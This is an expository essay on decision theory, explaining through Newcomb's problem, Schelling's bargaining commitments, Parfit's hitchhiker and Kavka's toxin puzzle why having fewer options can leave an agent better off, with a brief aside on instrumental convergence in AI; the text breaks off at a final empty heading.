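# Environments that reward an agent for visibly lacking options

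## How can having fewer options leave an agent better off?

In most settings having more options can only help an agent, but having fewer can leave it better off when someone or something else responds to what the agent could do, or to what it would do if the occasion arose. For example, a negotiator who is known to have no authority to make concessions may get better terms than a colleague with full authority, even though the colleague can do everything the first negotiator can.

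Economists have studied such settings since the 1950s, mostly as part of bargaining theory. Philosophers came to them through Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about two boxes of money and a predictor, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Why an extra option should not hurt

Suppose that each action *a* brings the agent a payoff *u(a)*, a number that measures how good the result is by the agent's own lights. An agent that makes no mistakes and has a set of options *S* will pick the best of them, so the whole set is worth the payoff of its best member:

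V(S) = the largest u(a) among the actions in S

When the agent has one more option, *x*, the new value is the larger of V(S) and u(x). If *x* is better than everything in *S*, the agent takes it and gains u(x) − V(S). Otherwise the agent ignores *x* and still gets V(S). So adding an option cannot lower the value.

Economists typically assume that having more options cannot leave a person worse off, according to *The Dual Nature of Choice* (Lusk and Norwood, 2007), which reports that real shoppers do not always behave that way. The philosopher David Velleman explains this intuition in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) in order to attack it. If we are not prone to mistakes, he writes, we will never exercise a harmful option, and we tend to think that an option we never exercise cannot harm us.

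The proof above is valid whatever the agent wants, since *u* can be any payoff function. But writing *u(a)* assumes that the payoff depends only on the action taken, and not on the other actions available or on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the payoff also depends on the set *S* of available actions, we can write it as *u(a, S)*. Adding *x* to the set then gives the agent another option, but it may also change the payoffs of the existing ones. If those payoffs all fall and *x* does not make up the loss, the agent ends up worse off, even if it never chooses *x*.

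It is often harmless to assume that an extra option leaves the others unchanged, because much of the world does not respond to what an agent could do. When a walker reaches a fork, the existence of the right-hand path does not make the left-hand path any muddier.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the clearest case in which the assumption fails. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. A predictor (a person, program or environment that forecasts the agent's action and sets the agent's payoffs accordingly) has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

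| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes in a footnote that in Nozick's original version, both boxes are opaque and the agent merely has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Neither detail affects the structure of the problem.

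Suppose the predictor is always right and an agent cannot take both boxes, perhaps because the transparent one is bolted to the floor. The predictor foresees that the agent will take only the opaque box, so the agent leaves with $1,000,000. This agent is inflexible, meaning that it cannot take the deviating action, taking both boxes. A flexible agent still can when the time comes. If it is the sort of agent that takes both, the predictor foresees that too, and the agent leaves with $1,000. The flexible agent ends up $999,000 poorer even though it had every option the inflexible agent had and one more.

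Compare what the same action is worth to each of them. For the inflexible agent, taking the opaque box alone is worth a million. For the flexible agent that was going to take both, the opaque box is empty, so taking it alone would be worth nothing. The extra option has drained the value out of the old one, which is just what the ordinary argument rules out by writing *u(a)*. (A flexible agent that would leave the thousand lying there does get its million. The damage comes from the option together with a disposition to use it, a disposition being what the agent would do in a situation, whether or not the situation arises.)

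An exact predictor is a convenience, and a surprisingly poor one will do. Say that the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever way the agent chooses. A one-boxer gets the million whenever the predictor is right, which averages *p* × $1,000,000. A two-boxer always gets the thousand and gets the million as well whenever the predictor is wrong, which averages $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. One-boxers therefore do better on average when

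p × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

which simplifies to 2*p* > 1.001, or *p* > 0.5005. A predictor that is right 90% of the time leaves one-boxers with $900,000 on average and two-boxers with $101,000. At 51% the averages are $510,000 and $491,000. Only when the predictor is practically tossing a coin do two-boxers come out ahead, and then by no more than the thousand in the transparent box.

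The philosopher David Lewis gave a general formula for the threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Declining the thousand has the higher expected value when the predictor's average accuracy exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis averages the agent's estimates of the predictor's success rates with one-boxers and with two-boxers, because the two rates may differ. The threshold is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money, and somewhat higher if each further dollar is worth less than the one before. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time, and if the two prizes were equal, no predictor could be accurate enough.

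What the agent ought to do is much more contentious than how much each agent leaves with. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the textbook method, which is to list the possible states of the world and weight the outcome of each act by the probabilities of the states, where the states must be independent of the acts. Here the relevant state is whether the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can put money in or take it out, so in one sense the state is independent of the choice, but in another sense it isn't, because anyone who learned the choice would learn a good deal about the contents.

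Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence of probabilities on acts in this theory as "causal rather than merely evidential". A follower of the theory assigns the same probability *q* to the $1,000,000 being in the box for both acts, because neither act affects the contents. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes, however good the predictor is.

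Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about the outcome. An agent who follows it takes the probability that the box is full to be *p* given one-boxing and 1 − *p* given two-boxing. This gives the same comparison as the averages above, so the agent takes one box whenever *p* exceeds 50.05%.

Lewis was a firm two-boxer because he would get his million or not regardless of whether he took the thousand, so taking it would leave him a thousand better off. This is consistent with agreeing that, with a decent predictor, an agent unable to take both boxes will leave richer than Lewis. Whether this difference in winnings counts against his way of choosing is a separate dispute.

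Lewis also argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In Lewis's version, two prisoners are in separate rooms. Each may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* declines the thousand. Each prisoner's choice serves as a forecast of the other's, to the extent that the two think alike. Two prisoners who could not take the thousand would leave with a million each, while two who can and do take it leave with a thousand each. Lewis observed that the forecast doesn't have to come first, and nobody has to think of it as a forecast. Some process only has to track the choice a little better than chance, and the money has to depend on that process. A setting is therefore Newcomb-like when its payoffs depend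 on both the agent's action and a forecast of that action.

### Negotiators, cashiers and dinner guests

Having fewer options can leave an agent better off when others predict its choices, as people do when they bargain. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he probably won't believe a claim that $16,000 is the limit. Schelling suggests that the buyer make the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this, so he accepts $16,000 if he prefers that to no sale, and the buyer is up to $4,000 better off than he would have been without the bet.

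This is a precommitment: the buyer takes a step in advance that removes or penalises a later option. Removing the option works as well. Schelling imagines a buyer's agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Either way, the seller has to know about the commitment, because otherwise, Schelling writes, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility".

Schelling's real-world cases include union officials who stir up their members before wage talks until the officials could not settle for less than $2 an hour even if they wished to, and an American executive branch that negotiates abroad under a law that Congress will plainly not reconvene to change. He offered these cases to suggest that the tactic is plausible, and he conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used it deliberately or by accident. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short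 memoir of his work, he recalls having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it continually in practice during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Lacking an option can also protect people who aren't bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) gives the example of the secret ballot, which takes away a voter's power to prove how she voted. Threatening her is pointless because the person making the threat could not tell whether she had complied. She is safer without the option of proving her vote, though she might occasionally have wanted to use it.

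In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988, first published in 1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin challenges the view that an extra choice cannot leave you worse off because you need not use it unless you want to, according to a Pomona College lecturer's course notes. The best-known case, which Velleman describes while explaining Dworkin, is that of a night cashier in a convenience store who does not want to be able to open the safe.

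A cashier who knows the combination to a safe would open it with a gun at his head, and he would be right to. A robber can work this out, which makes the cashier worth robbing. The cashier would most like not to be robbed, but if he is robbed, he would rather open the safe than not. Knowing the combination lets him open it during a robbery, but if he didn't know it, and robbers knew that, they would leave him alone. So he can be right to open the safe and still consistently wish he had never been able to. Schelling noticed commercial uses of the same idea in trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the lock, and in the time locks on bank vaults.

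Velleman uses the union negotiator to show that an option can hurt an agent whether or not he uses it, which the one-line proof about V(S) can make hard to see. If the members authorize their leader to offer a pay cut, management may refuse to settle for anything less, according to the later version of *Against the Right to Die*. The leader must then either offer the cut or call a strike, and even the better of these is worse than the contract he might have had without the authority. Velleman says that choosing well at that point only cuts one's losses.

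An extra option can leave an agent worse off even when nobody predicts what the agent will do, as in Velleman's example of a dinner invitation. Before you invite me, I am absent from your table by default. Once you have invited me, I can stay away only by refusing, and refusing may be worse for me than coming. The invitation changes what my absence *means* to other people, and therefore my payoff from staying away. In the notation used earlier, the payoff here depends directly on the set of options, whereas the cashier suffers because a robber has estimated what he would do.

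Velleman's main subject is euthanasia, and his argument there is mostly of this second kind. He assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly, but he still thinks a formal right to die would harm some who never exercise it. A patient whose survival everyone had taken for granted would now be surviving by choice, and might have to justify that choice to an impatient family. He says the difficulties often arise because other people can see that one has the option. He grants that some patients would rightly welcome the option, and he said in 1992 that he was very far from an all-things-considered judgment.

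Fewer options can also help a person who is weak-willed or finds deliberation difficult, and Schwartz argues that abundant choice often makes people miserable. These problems come from the chooser, so an agent that chose without error or effort would not have them, though it would still have the cashier's problem.

This bears on instrumental convergence, an important claim in discussions of advanced AI, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and open options. The ordinary argument for keeping options open works for any payoff function, so it seems to give every agent a reason to do so, whatever its goals. But it assumes that nothing in the environment responds to the options themselves. Where robbers, sellers or predictors do respond to them, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants world peace both lose that particular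 reason. How much this weakens the general claim depends on how often agents face such environments.

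## Must the agent be unable to deviate, or is it enough that it would not?

Robbers leave the night cashier alone because he cannot open the safe. If he knew the combination but would never use it, whatever anyone did to him, robbers who knew this would have just as little reason to come. So an agent may not need to lose an option, as long as it would never take it. Whether that is enough depends on what the other party responds to, and on whether an agent can become unwilling just by deciding to be.

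### Four agents in front of the same boxes

In Newcomb's problem, deviating means taking the thousand dollars as well as the opaque box. Suppose four agents face this choice. The *bolted* agent has never been able to take the thousand, because the transparent box containing it is bolted to the floor. The *abstainer* could take it but never would. The *binder* could once have taken it, but bolted the box down before the predictor made its forecast. The *impostor* can take it and will, but has persuaded everyone that it can't.

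| Agent | Able to take the thousand? | Takes it? | Winnings with an exact predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted | No | No | $1,000,000 |
| Abstainer | Yes | No | $1,000,000 |
| Binder | Not any more | No | $1,000,000 |
| Impostor | Yes | Yes | $1,000 |

An exact predictor responds only to what the agent will do. The bolted agent, the abstainer and the binder all leave the thousand where it is, so each gets the million, whether the cause is a bolt or the agent's own character. The impostor's reputation doesn't help it. Against a predictor that went by reputation, it would get $1,001,000, more than any of the others, but such a predictor would not be exact. A commenter on Chappell's blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the general point that you usually benefit from the other player *believing* you will act against your interests, and you have to mean it only if the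 other player can't be fooled.

With an exact predictor, it is enough that the agent would not deviate. An evidential decision theorist is already an abstainer, since leaving the thousand dollars is evidence that the opaque box is full. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever it thinks is in them, but it can still become a binder if someone offers it a bolt to lock away the thousand before the prediction is made.

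If the offer comes before the prediction, accepting the bolt causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing, so the agent gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 it would get by declining. The agent accepts, and would pay up to $999,000 for the bolt. If the offer comes an hour after the prediction, the bolt can no longer affect what is in the opaque box and would only cost the agent $1,000. The agent declines, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, because the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. It would now accept the bolt only if it were paid more than $1,000.

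The agent's goals and reasoning have not changed in that hour. The causal decision theorist knows that agents who accept the late bolt receive a million, but it doesn't think that accepting would cause the million to be there. It values a precommitment only while making one can still affect the forecast.

### A ride out of the desert

The best-known case in which a person needs to be an abstainer comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). My car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and I manage to stop the only other driver. I have no money on me, so I promise her a large reward if she takes me home. I am also "transparent" (I can't lie convincingly) and "never self-denying" (I never do what I believe will be worse for me). Once I am home, paying would be worse for me, so I know that I won't pay. The driver can tell, and I spend the night in the desert.

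The driver rewards the disposition to pay on arrival. I have every reason to want that disposition, since it would get me home, but I can't acquire it simply by deciding to pay. As Parfit puts it, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To decide to pay, I must already believe that I am not the sort of person who always does what is best for himself.

Evidential decision theory doesn't help the hitchhiker as it helped the agent in Newcomb's problem. Once I am at my front door, I already know that the driver picked me up, so paying her gives me no further evidence about whether she would. A binding contract would help. If I could sign one in the desert, with an enforceable penalty larger than the reward, paying would be better for me and the driver could see that. It doesn't matter to her whether my conscience or a court makes me pay.

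### The toxin puzzle

In the hitchhiker's case, the driver cares about the hitchhiker's disposition only because it leads to payment. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case where the reward depends on the intention alone. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You needn't drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind after that.

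You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But you can foresee tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can't get around this by planning to intend to drink and then change your mind after midnight, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

Your son suggests binding yourself: promise someone who won't release you that you will drink, or arrange for your assets to go to your least favourite political party, or for a hitman to kill you, if you fail to drink. Any of these would give you a reason to drink, and so a real intention to do it, but the contract forbids them, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. You hope that people who got the offer before you won the million if and only if they drank, as in Newcomb's problem, but you are the first to get it (or, in Kavka's alternative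 version, past winners drank less often than past losers).

The billionaire rewards only the intention. If you could sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin and then pour it away at lunchtime, you would keep the money. Kavka thinks willpower can't produce that intention, because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, not an inner command you can issue on cue. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and only reasons to drink could support the intention. He compares this with belief, since an offer of a million dollars to believe that it was raining would give you no evidence of rain.

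### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit's third case is named after Schelling, who argued that being visibly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. A man breaks into my house, hears me calling the police, and orders me to open the safe where I keep my gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and he says he will start shooting my children one by one unless he has the gold in five. If I open the safe, he may well kill us all anyway, since we could give the police the number of his car. If I refuse, he may kill a child to show that he is serious.

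I have a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and I drink some before the robber can stop me. I stagger around telling him that I love my children, so he should please kill them. He tries torture, and I ask him to go on. No threat can now make me open the safe, so his best course is to run. He also has less reason to kill me, because I am in no state to write down his number plate.

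In Parfit's armed robbery case, the father benefits from being unable to deviate. He takes a drug that makes him insane, so he can no longer respond to the robber's threats to shoot his children. Resolving to ignore the threats would not have worked, because a sane father would open the safe when the robber raised the gun, and both men would know it. Pretending to be insane could work, however. In a later essay, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) grants that it would be better merely to *appear* insane, and adds the assumption that the robber would know if the father hadn't really taken the drug.

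The cashier lost his option before any robber arrived. I lose mine during the robbery, after the threat, but the drug still works because the robber has yet to decide what to do next. A precommitment must take effect before the other party's last relevant decision, which comes when the driver decides whether to unlock her door, when the midnight scan runs, or when the predictor fills the box.

### If it pays to be disposed to do something, is it rational to do it?

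Nobody in this debate denies that the hitchhiker would be better off trustworthy. Philosophers disagree about what he should do once he is home.

David Gauthier defended keeping such promises in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's outline of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share that disposition, because it brings the most benefit one can in practice get from dealing with them, and it is then rational to act on it. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximizer. The argument relies on other people being able to tell, at least some of the time, who means to keep a promise. People who would break promises whenever it was to their advantage would then be shut out of beneficial agreements.

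The contentious step is from having the disposition to acting on it. On the ordinary self-interest theory, an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for herself. Gauthier applied that test to dispositions, and counted an act as rational if it came from a disposition that passed. On his view, the hitchhiker who pays acts rationally even though he knows paying is worse for him.

Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denied that this makes it rational to act on it. In his first counterexample, the robbery, it is rational for him to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is crazy. In the later essay, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful, since they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit then changed the story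 so that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does, and his ravings achieve nothing. They still come from an advantageous disposition, so on Gauthier's view they are rational, which Parfit found very hard to believe. He used the term "rational irrationality" for cases where it is rational to make oneself act irrationally.

His other counterexample involves two people on a desert island. You have a bomb and a known disposition to carry out your threats at any cost, and you have made me your slave. I then become someone who ignores threats at any cost, and you can see this, so threatening me is pointless and I am free. One day you forget that I ignore threats, and you tell me that you will blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I know that you will do it, but I act on my disposition and refuse, and we both die. Parfit says that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer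 but not to refuse the coconut.

Gauthier at first accepted that the islander should refuse the coconut. He later held that one should act on a disposition only if one can still reasonably believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had once saved the islander's life, so that acquiring it was worthwhile overall, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On the revised view, the islander should still refuse and die within sight of rescue. Parfit suggested that Gauthier could avoid this result by asking whether having the disposition is an advantage *now*. That would save the islander, but Gauthier would lose the case he cared about, because trustworthiness is an advantage while people are negotiating an agreement and may no longer be one when the time comes to keep it. The hitchhiker, for example, got home because he was trustworthy,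 but now his trustworthiness only costs him money.

Gauthier also argued that if we adopt a policy, we can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy doesn't require them. Being insane protects me from the robber, and the burnt manuscripts are a regrettable side effect. I can accept the insanity without endorsing the burning, just as I can accept a treatment without endorsing its side effects.

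Parfit seems right that the general step fails, since it would make almost any behaviour rational if a profitable enough condition were attached. But his most vivid counterexamples involve threats and madness, and they don't show that the hitchhiker is irrational to pay. Gauthier later proposed a narrower principle that might separate the cases, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). As MacIntosh describes it in another essay, a rational person does not carry out an intention if she expects that doing so will leave her worse off than if she had never formed it. The hitchhiker who pays is still better off than if he had never intended to pay, because he is at home, and the toxin drinker is ill but a millionaire, so both should go ahead. Someone whose threat of mutual destruction has failed would be worse off carrying it out than if she had never made it, so she should not carry it out.

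This fits many people's intuitions better. But according to MacIntosh's summary, it is also never rational to form an intention that fails the test, so an agent who follows it can't sincerely make a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. The agent therefore loses whatever protection such threats would have given it against people who can read its intentions. The test also resembles the retreat that Parfit attacked with the rescue party example, so his objection probably applies to it too.

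*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a repaired version of Gauthier's position on different grounds. It argues that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or causal decision theory, and that the disposition-based theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

### Resolute choice

Most of the ways of becoming inflexible described so far rely on some outside means, such as a bolt, a hitman or a drug. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that rational agents should often be able to manage without them. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, he calls precommitment a second-best solution because it uses scarce resources and brings choices only partly into line with the rules that people would benefit from following. His alternative is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and then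 carrying it out because one adopted it, even if another action would suit one's preferences better when the moment comes.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out the argument that McClennen and Gauthier share, in which being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns. A person who always chooses the action that best serves their concerns never gets the money offered for planning to drink the toxin, but a resolute person does. So the best way of deliberating must include some resoluteness, and a person who did well to plan on drinking the toxin is rationally required to drink it. The entry compares this with Warren Quinn's thought experiment, in which a man gets $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current through his body by a step too small to feel, and can never permanently turn it back down. According to the entry, it is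 widely agreed that he should resist the temptation to keep going, but not that it is rational to drink the toxin.

Michael Bratman's theory of planning shows why the cases might differ. Bratman also thinks that rational people often stick to plans against their current preferences, but he gives weight to whether they would regret abandoning the plan. Quinn's man will regret it if he keeps turning up the current until he is in agony, and so will someone who spends her retirement savings on small treats. Someone who has received the million and poured away the toxin will have nothing to regret, so the prospect of regret gives them no reason to drink it.

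A resolute agent is an abstainer. It can still refuse to pay the driver but doesn't, and it needs no contract or hypnosis to bind it. But it gets this benefit only if it really believes it should follow through. Kavka's chooser can't form the intention to drink because he sees no reason to drink. If McClennen convinced him that having planned to drink was itself a reason, he could form the intention and collect the money. Two people with the same desires might therefore earn very different amounts because they accept different theories of rationality. Parfit allowed for this and said that it might well be in our interests to believe Gauthier's view, but that a belief can benefit us and still be false.

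### Where being unable and being unwilling part company

An exact predictor of actions has no reason to treat an agent that won't deviate differently from one that can't. Parfit does distinguish them. He says that if only a person's own desires or dispositions stop her from acting differently, she could have acted differently in the sense that matters for judging whether she acted rationally. On this view, a man who can't bring himself to give in to a threat and hand over a coconut is still able to do so, whereas a man tied to a mast is unable to steer. In less idealised settings, this difference affects what the agents get.

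One such setting is a predictor that makes mistakes. In the coconut threat, you forget that I would not give in and predict that I will. An islander who had made himself physically unable to give in would have died because of your mistake, while one who was merely very unwilling might have come to his senses in time. A natural suggestion is a disposition to ignore threats unless doing so would be disastrous. Parfit reports Gauthier's response that any qualification might reduce the value of having the disposition. On the island, every threat is a threat of disaster, so with that exception the disposition would never apply.

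A detector that makes mistakes also rewards some impostors. Wapner (2024) reworks the toxin puzzle with a lie detector in place of Kavka's perfect scanner, and reports estimates that present methods correctly identify both true and false statements with a probability of 0.7 to 0.8. A person who falsely claims to intend to drink would then win the $1 million prize 20% to 30% of the time, for an average of $200,000 to $300,000 and no illness. A person who sincerely intends to drink would average $700,000 to $800,000, so sincerity still pays much better for anyone who can manage it.

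An abstainer is less dependable than a binder when a temptation arises that the agent didn't foresee. The *Dynamic Choice* entry describes how the value people place on a reward rises steeply as it gets close, so that a small treat available today can overtake a larger one that they preferred last month. A saver with this pattern may sincerely expect to save, and pass a lie detector test, but be wrong about herself. She does better with a scheme that deducts the money from her pay and penalises withdrawals. Odysseus, who expected the Sirens to change his mind, had himself tied to the mast. Similarly, the hitchhiker may sincerely promise in the desert to pay his driver, then get home to an unpaid medical bill that tempts him to keep the money. Someone relying on the agent therefore has a reason to prefer a binding contract to a sincere promise.

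Whether the agent cannot deviate or merely would not matters most when it is rewarded first and can reconsider afterwards. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit noted that it is most profitable to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested, so long as one can get away with it. The later essay adds that a person who could shed her trustworthiness just long enough to break one promise unseen would do better still. Chappell makes the corresponding point about Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer envies the one-boxer's disposition at the time of the prediction but would then like to abandon it and take both boxes.

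Whether an agent can collect the reward and then deviate depends on what the payer measures. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the payer scans at midnight for an intention to drink the toxin the next day, so an agent who sincerely changes its mind at breakfast keeps the money. A predictor that forecasts the final act, as in Newcomb's problem, would anticipate this change of mind and leave the box empty. A payer who can detect only an agent's present state of mind therefore has good reason to also require a constraint that makes deviation impossible, because the constraint will still hold after payment.

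## Do the riches of inflexible agents show that flexible ones choose badly?

The bolted agent ends up richer than the causal decision theorist who takes both boxes, but that can't show it chose better, because it had no choice. The abstainer is a harder case for the causal decision theorist, because it had the same two options, turned down a thousand dollars, and is rich. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers about such cases by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

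### The taunt as an argument

Spelled out, the taunt has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One-boxers foreseeably end up richer, on average, than two-boxers.
2. A rule of choice is defective if it foreseeably leaves its followers poorer than a rival rule would.
3. So causal decision theory, whose followers take both boxes, is defective.

Both sides accept the first premise, which is simple arithmetic. The second is hard to state fairly. If it means that an option is rational only if the people who choose it win the most on average, then, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, anyone who accepts it has already sided with evidential decision theorists, because that average is what they maximise. He prefers to treat the taunt as an inference to the best explanation, where the best explanation of one-boxers being richer is that they choose better.

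Allan Gibbard and William Harper had offered a different explanation in 1978. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the people he expects to act irrationally, irrational people will get rich. Lewis gave the same explanation in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that two-boxers never had a choice about the million because there was no million by the time they chose.

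Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this too. He imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational by evidential standards. The same contradiction follows if the choice is taking both boxes, so there can be no such predictor. A one-boxer can therefore never know in advance, as a two-boxer can, that the choice he considers irrational is the one that comes with a million. Lewis regretfully called it a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently think that the riches prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

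### Did the two-boxers ever have a chance?

Wells illustrates the two-boxers' excuse with a variant he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at your eyes the day before and puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she judges them to be blue. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue gives up $1,000 each time and is rich only because of his eyes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is just like this, with a brain scan in place of the eye test. The predictor looks for some neural property that is common in one-boxers and rare in two-boxers, and puts the million in the opaque box for people who have it, whatever they then choose.

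One-boxers can reject the comparison between Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem. In Bluecomb, you know your own eye colour, so your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. Evidential decision theorists therefore take both boxes, as Wells himself notes. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know what the scan found, and your choice is the best evidence you have.

Ahmed (2019) attacks the excuse more directly in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. He borrows a character from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on free will, a man called Black who monitors Jones and will step in if Jones is about to make a choice that Black doesn't want. Jones happens to choose what Black wants, so Black never acts, but Frankfurt held that Jones could not have done otherwise.

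In Ahmed's version, Jones can press a button marked O, which pays him $1,000, or one marked M, which pays nothing. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to press M. If the pattern appears, Black reprograms the machine to add a million to the payout of either button. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones did have an opportunity to get a million, because nobody was stopping him from pressing M and Black had made it impossible for him to press M without getting a million.

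This argument only works against people who agree that Black takes options away from Jones in Frankfurt's original story. A two-boxer could also object, as Ahmed discusses, that Jones was unable to press M because his brain never showed the pattern. If that is right, Jones was no more able to press M than the bolted agent is to take the thousand, and he would be much less flexible than two-boxers usually think they are.

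### Cases where evidential decision theorists end up poorer

Wells also wanted a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and evidential decision theorists still do worse. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. After the coin lands, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay, then sets a light. She turns it on if the box holds the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and she expects you to pay. In the other two cases she tosses another coin to set the light. You can look at the light before you decide, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

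An evidential decision theorist who looks at the light will pay for the box whatever she sees. Suppose the predictor is exact:

- **The light is on.** If she pays, the predictor expected her to, and then the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying is worth a certain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the bill, and she averages about $2,667.
- **The light is off.** If she takes the box for free, it must hold the bill, and she loses $4,000. If she pays, there is a one-in-three chance of the cheque, and she loses about $3,667 on average.

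The evidential decision theorist foresees that she would waste $3,000 if she looked at the light, so she pays $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a month on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 a month on average. Only a fair coin determined what was in the box, so the evidential decision theorist can't blame her losses on a lack of opportunity.

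Wells grants that in this case the evidential decision theorist would do as well as the causal decision theorist if she could bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for free. But the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either and still does well, so Wells doesn't accept that this inability explains the gap between them.

Ahmed (2020) replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has described no decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed identifies four problems that Wells's example might describe and argues that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal decision theorists in each. He also offers a case in which causal decision theorists do worse despite having the same opportunities.

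One of Ahmed's complaints is that the two agents don't start from the same position. They expect to use different theories at the second step, so they have different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson (2024) seems right to doubt, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, that a defender of the taunt can say this. In Newcomb's problem, too, the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original taunt is also unfair.

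Weatherson also has an example that avoids the complaint. A fair coin lands, and Chooser sees it but Demon doesn't. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and Demon then guesses how the coin landed. Demon has already predicted, very accurately, what Chooser would announce after heads and after tails, so an announcement can give the coin away. If it doesn't, or if it surprises him, he guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are:

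| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "Up". After tails, an evidential decision theorist reasons that if she says "Down", Demon will have expected it, will work out that the coin landed tails, and will leave her with 44. If she says "Up", he will have expected "Up" after either result and will guess at random, leaving her with 34 on average. So she says "Down". But because she says "Down" after tails, saying "Up" after heads lets Demon work out that the coin landed heads, and she gets 40 instead of an even chance of 400. She averages 42. Followers of one version of causal decision theory say "Up" both times, so Demon never learns how the coin landed, and they average 127. An agent who visibly couldn't say "Down"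 would also average 127.

Weatherson concludes that the taunt proves too much and that evidential decision theorists can't coherently use it. He doesn't conclude that evidential decision theory is wrong. If the 400 were any positive number below 60, the evidential decision theorist would come out ahead, even though that number doesn't affect what to say after tails, the only point where the two theories disagree. Wells's argument likewise proves too much if anyone takes it as a proof that causal decision theory is right.

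### Having money and making it

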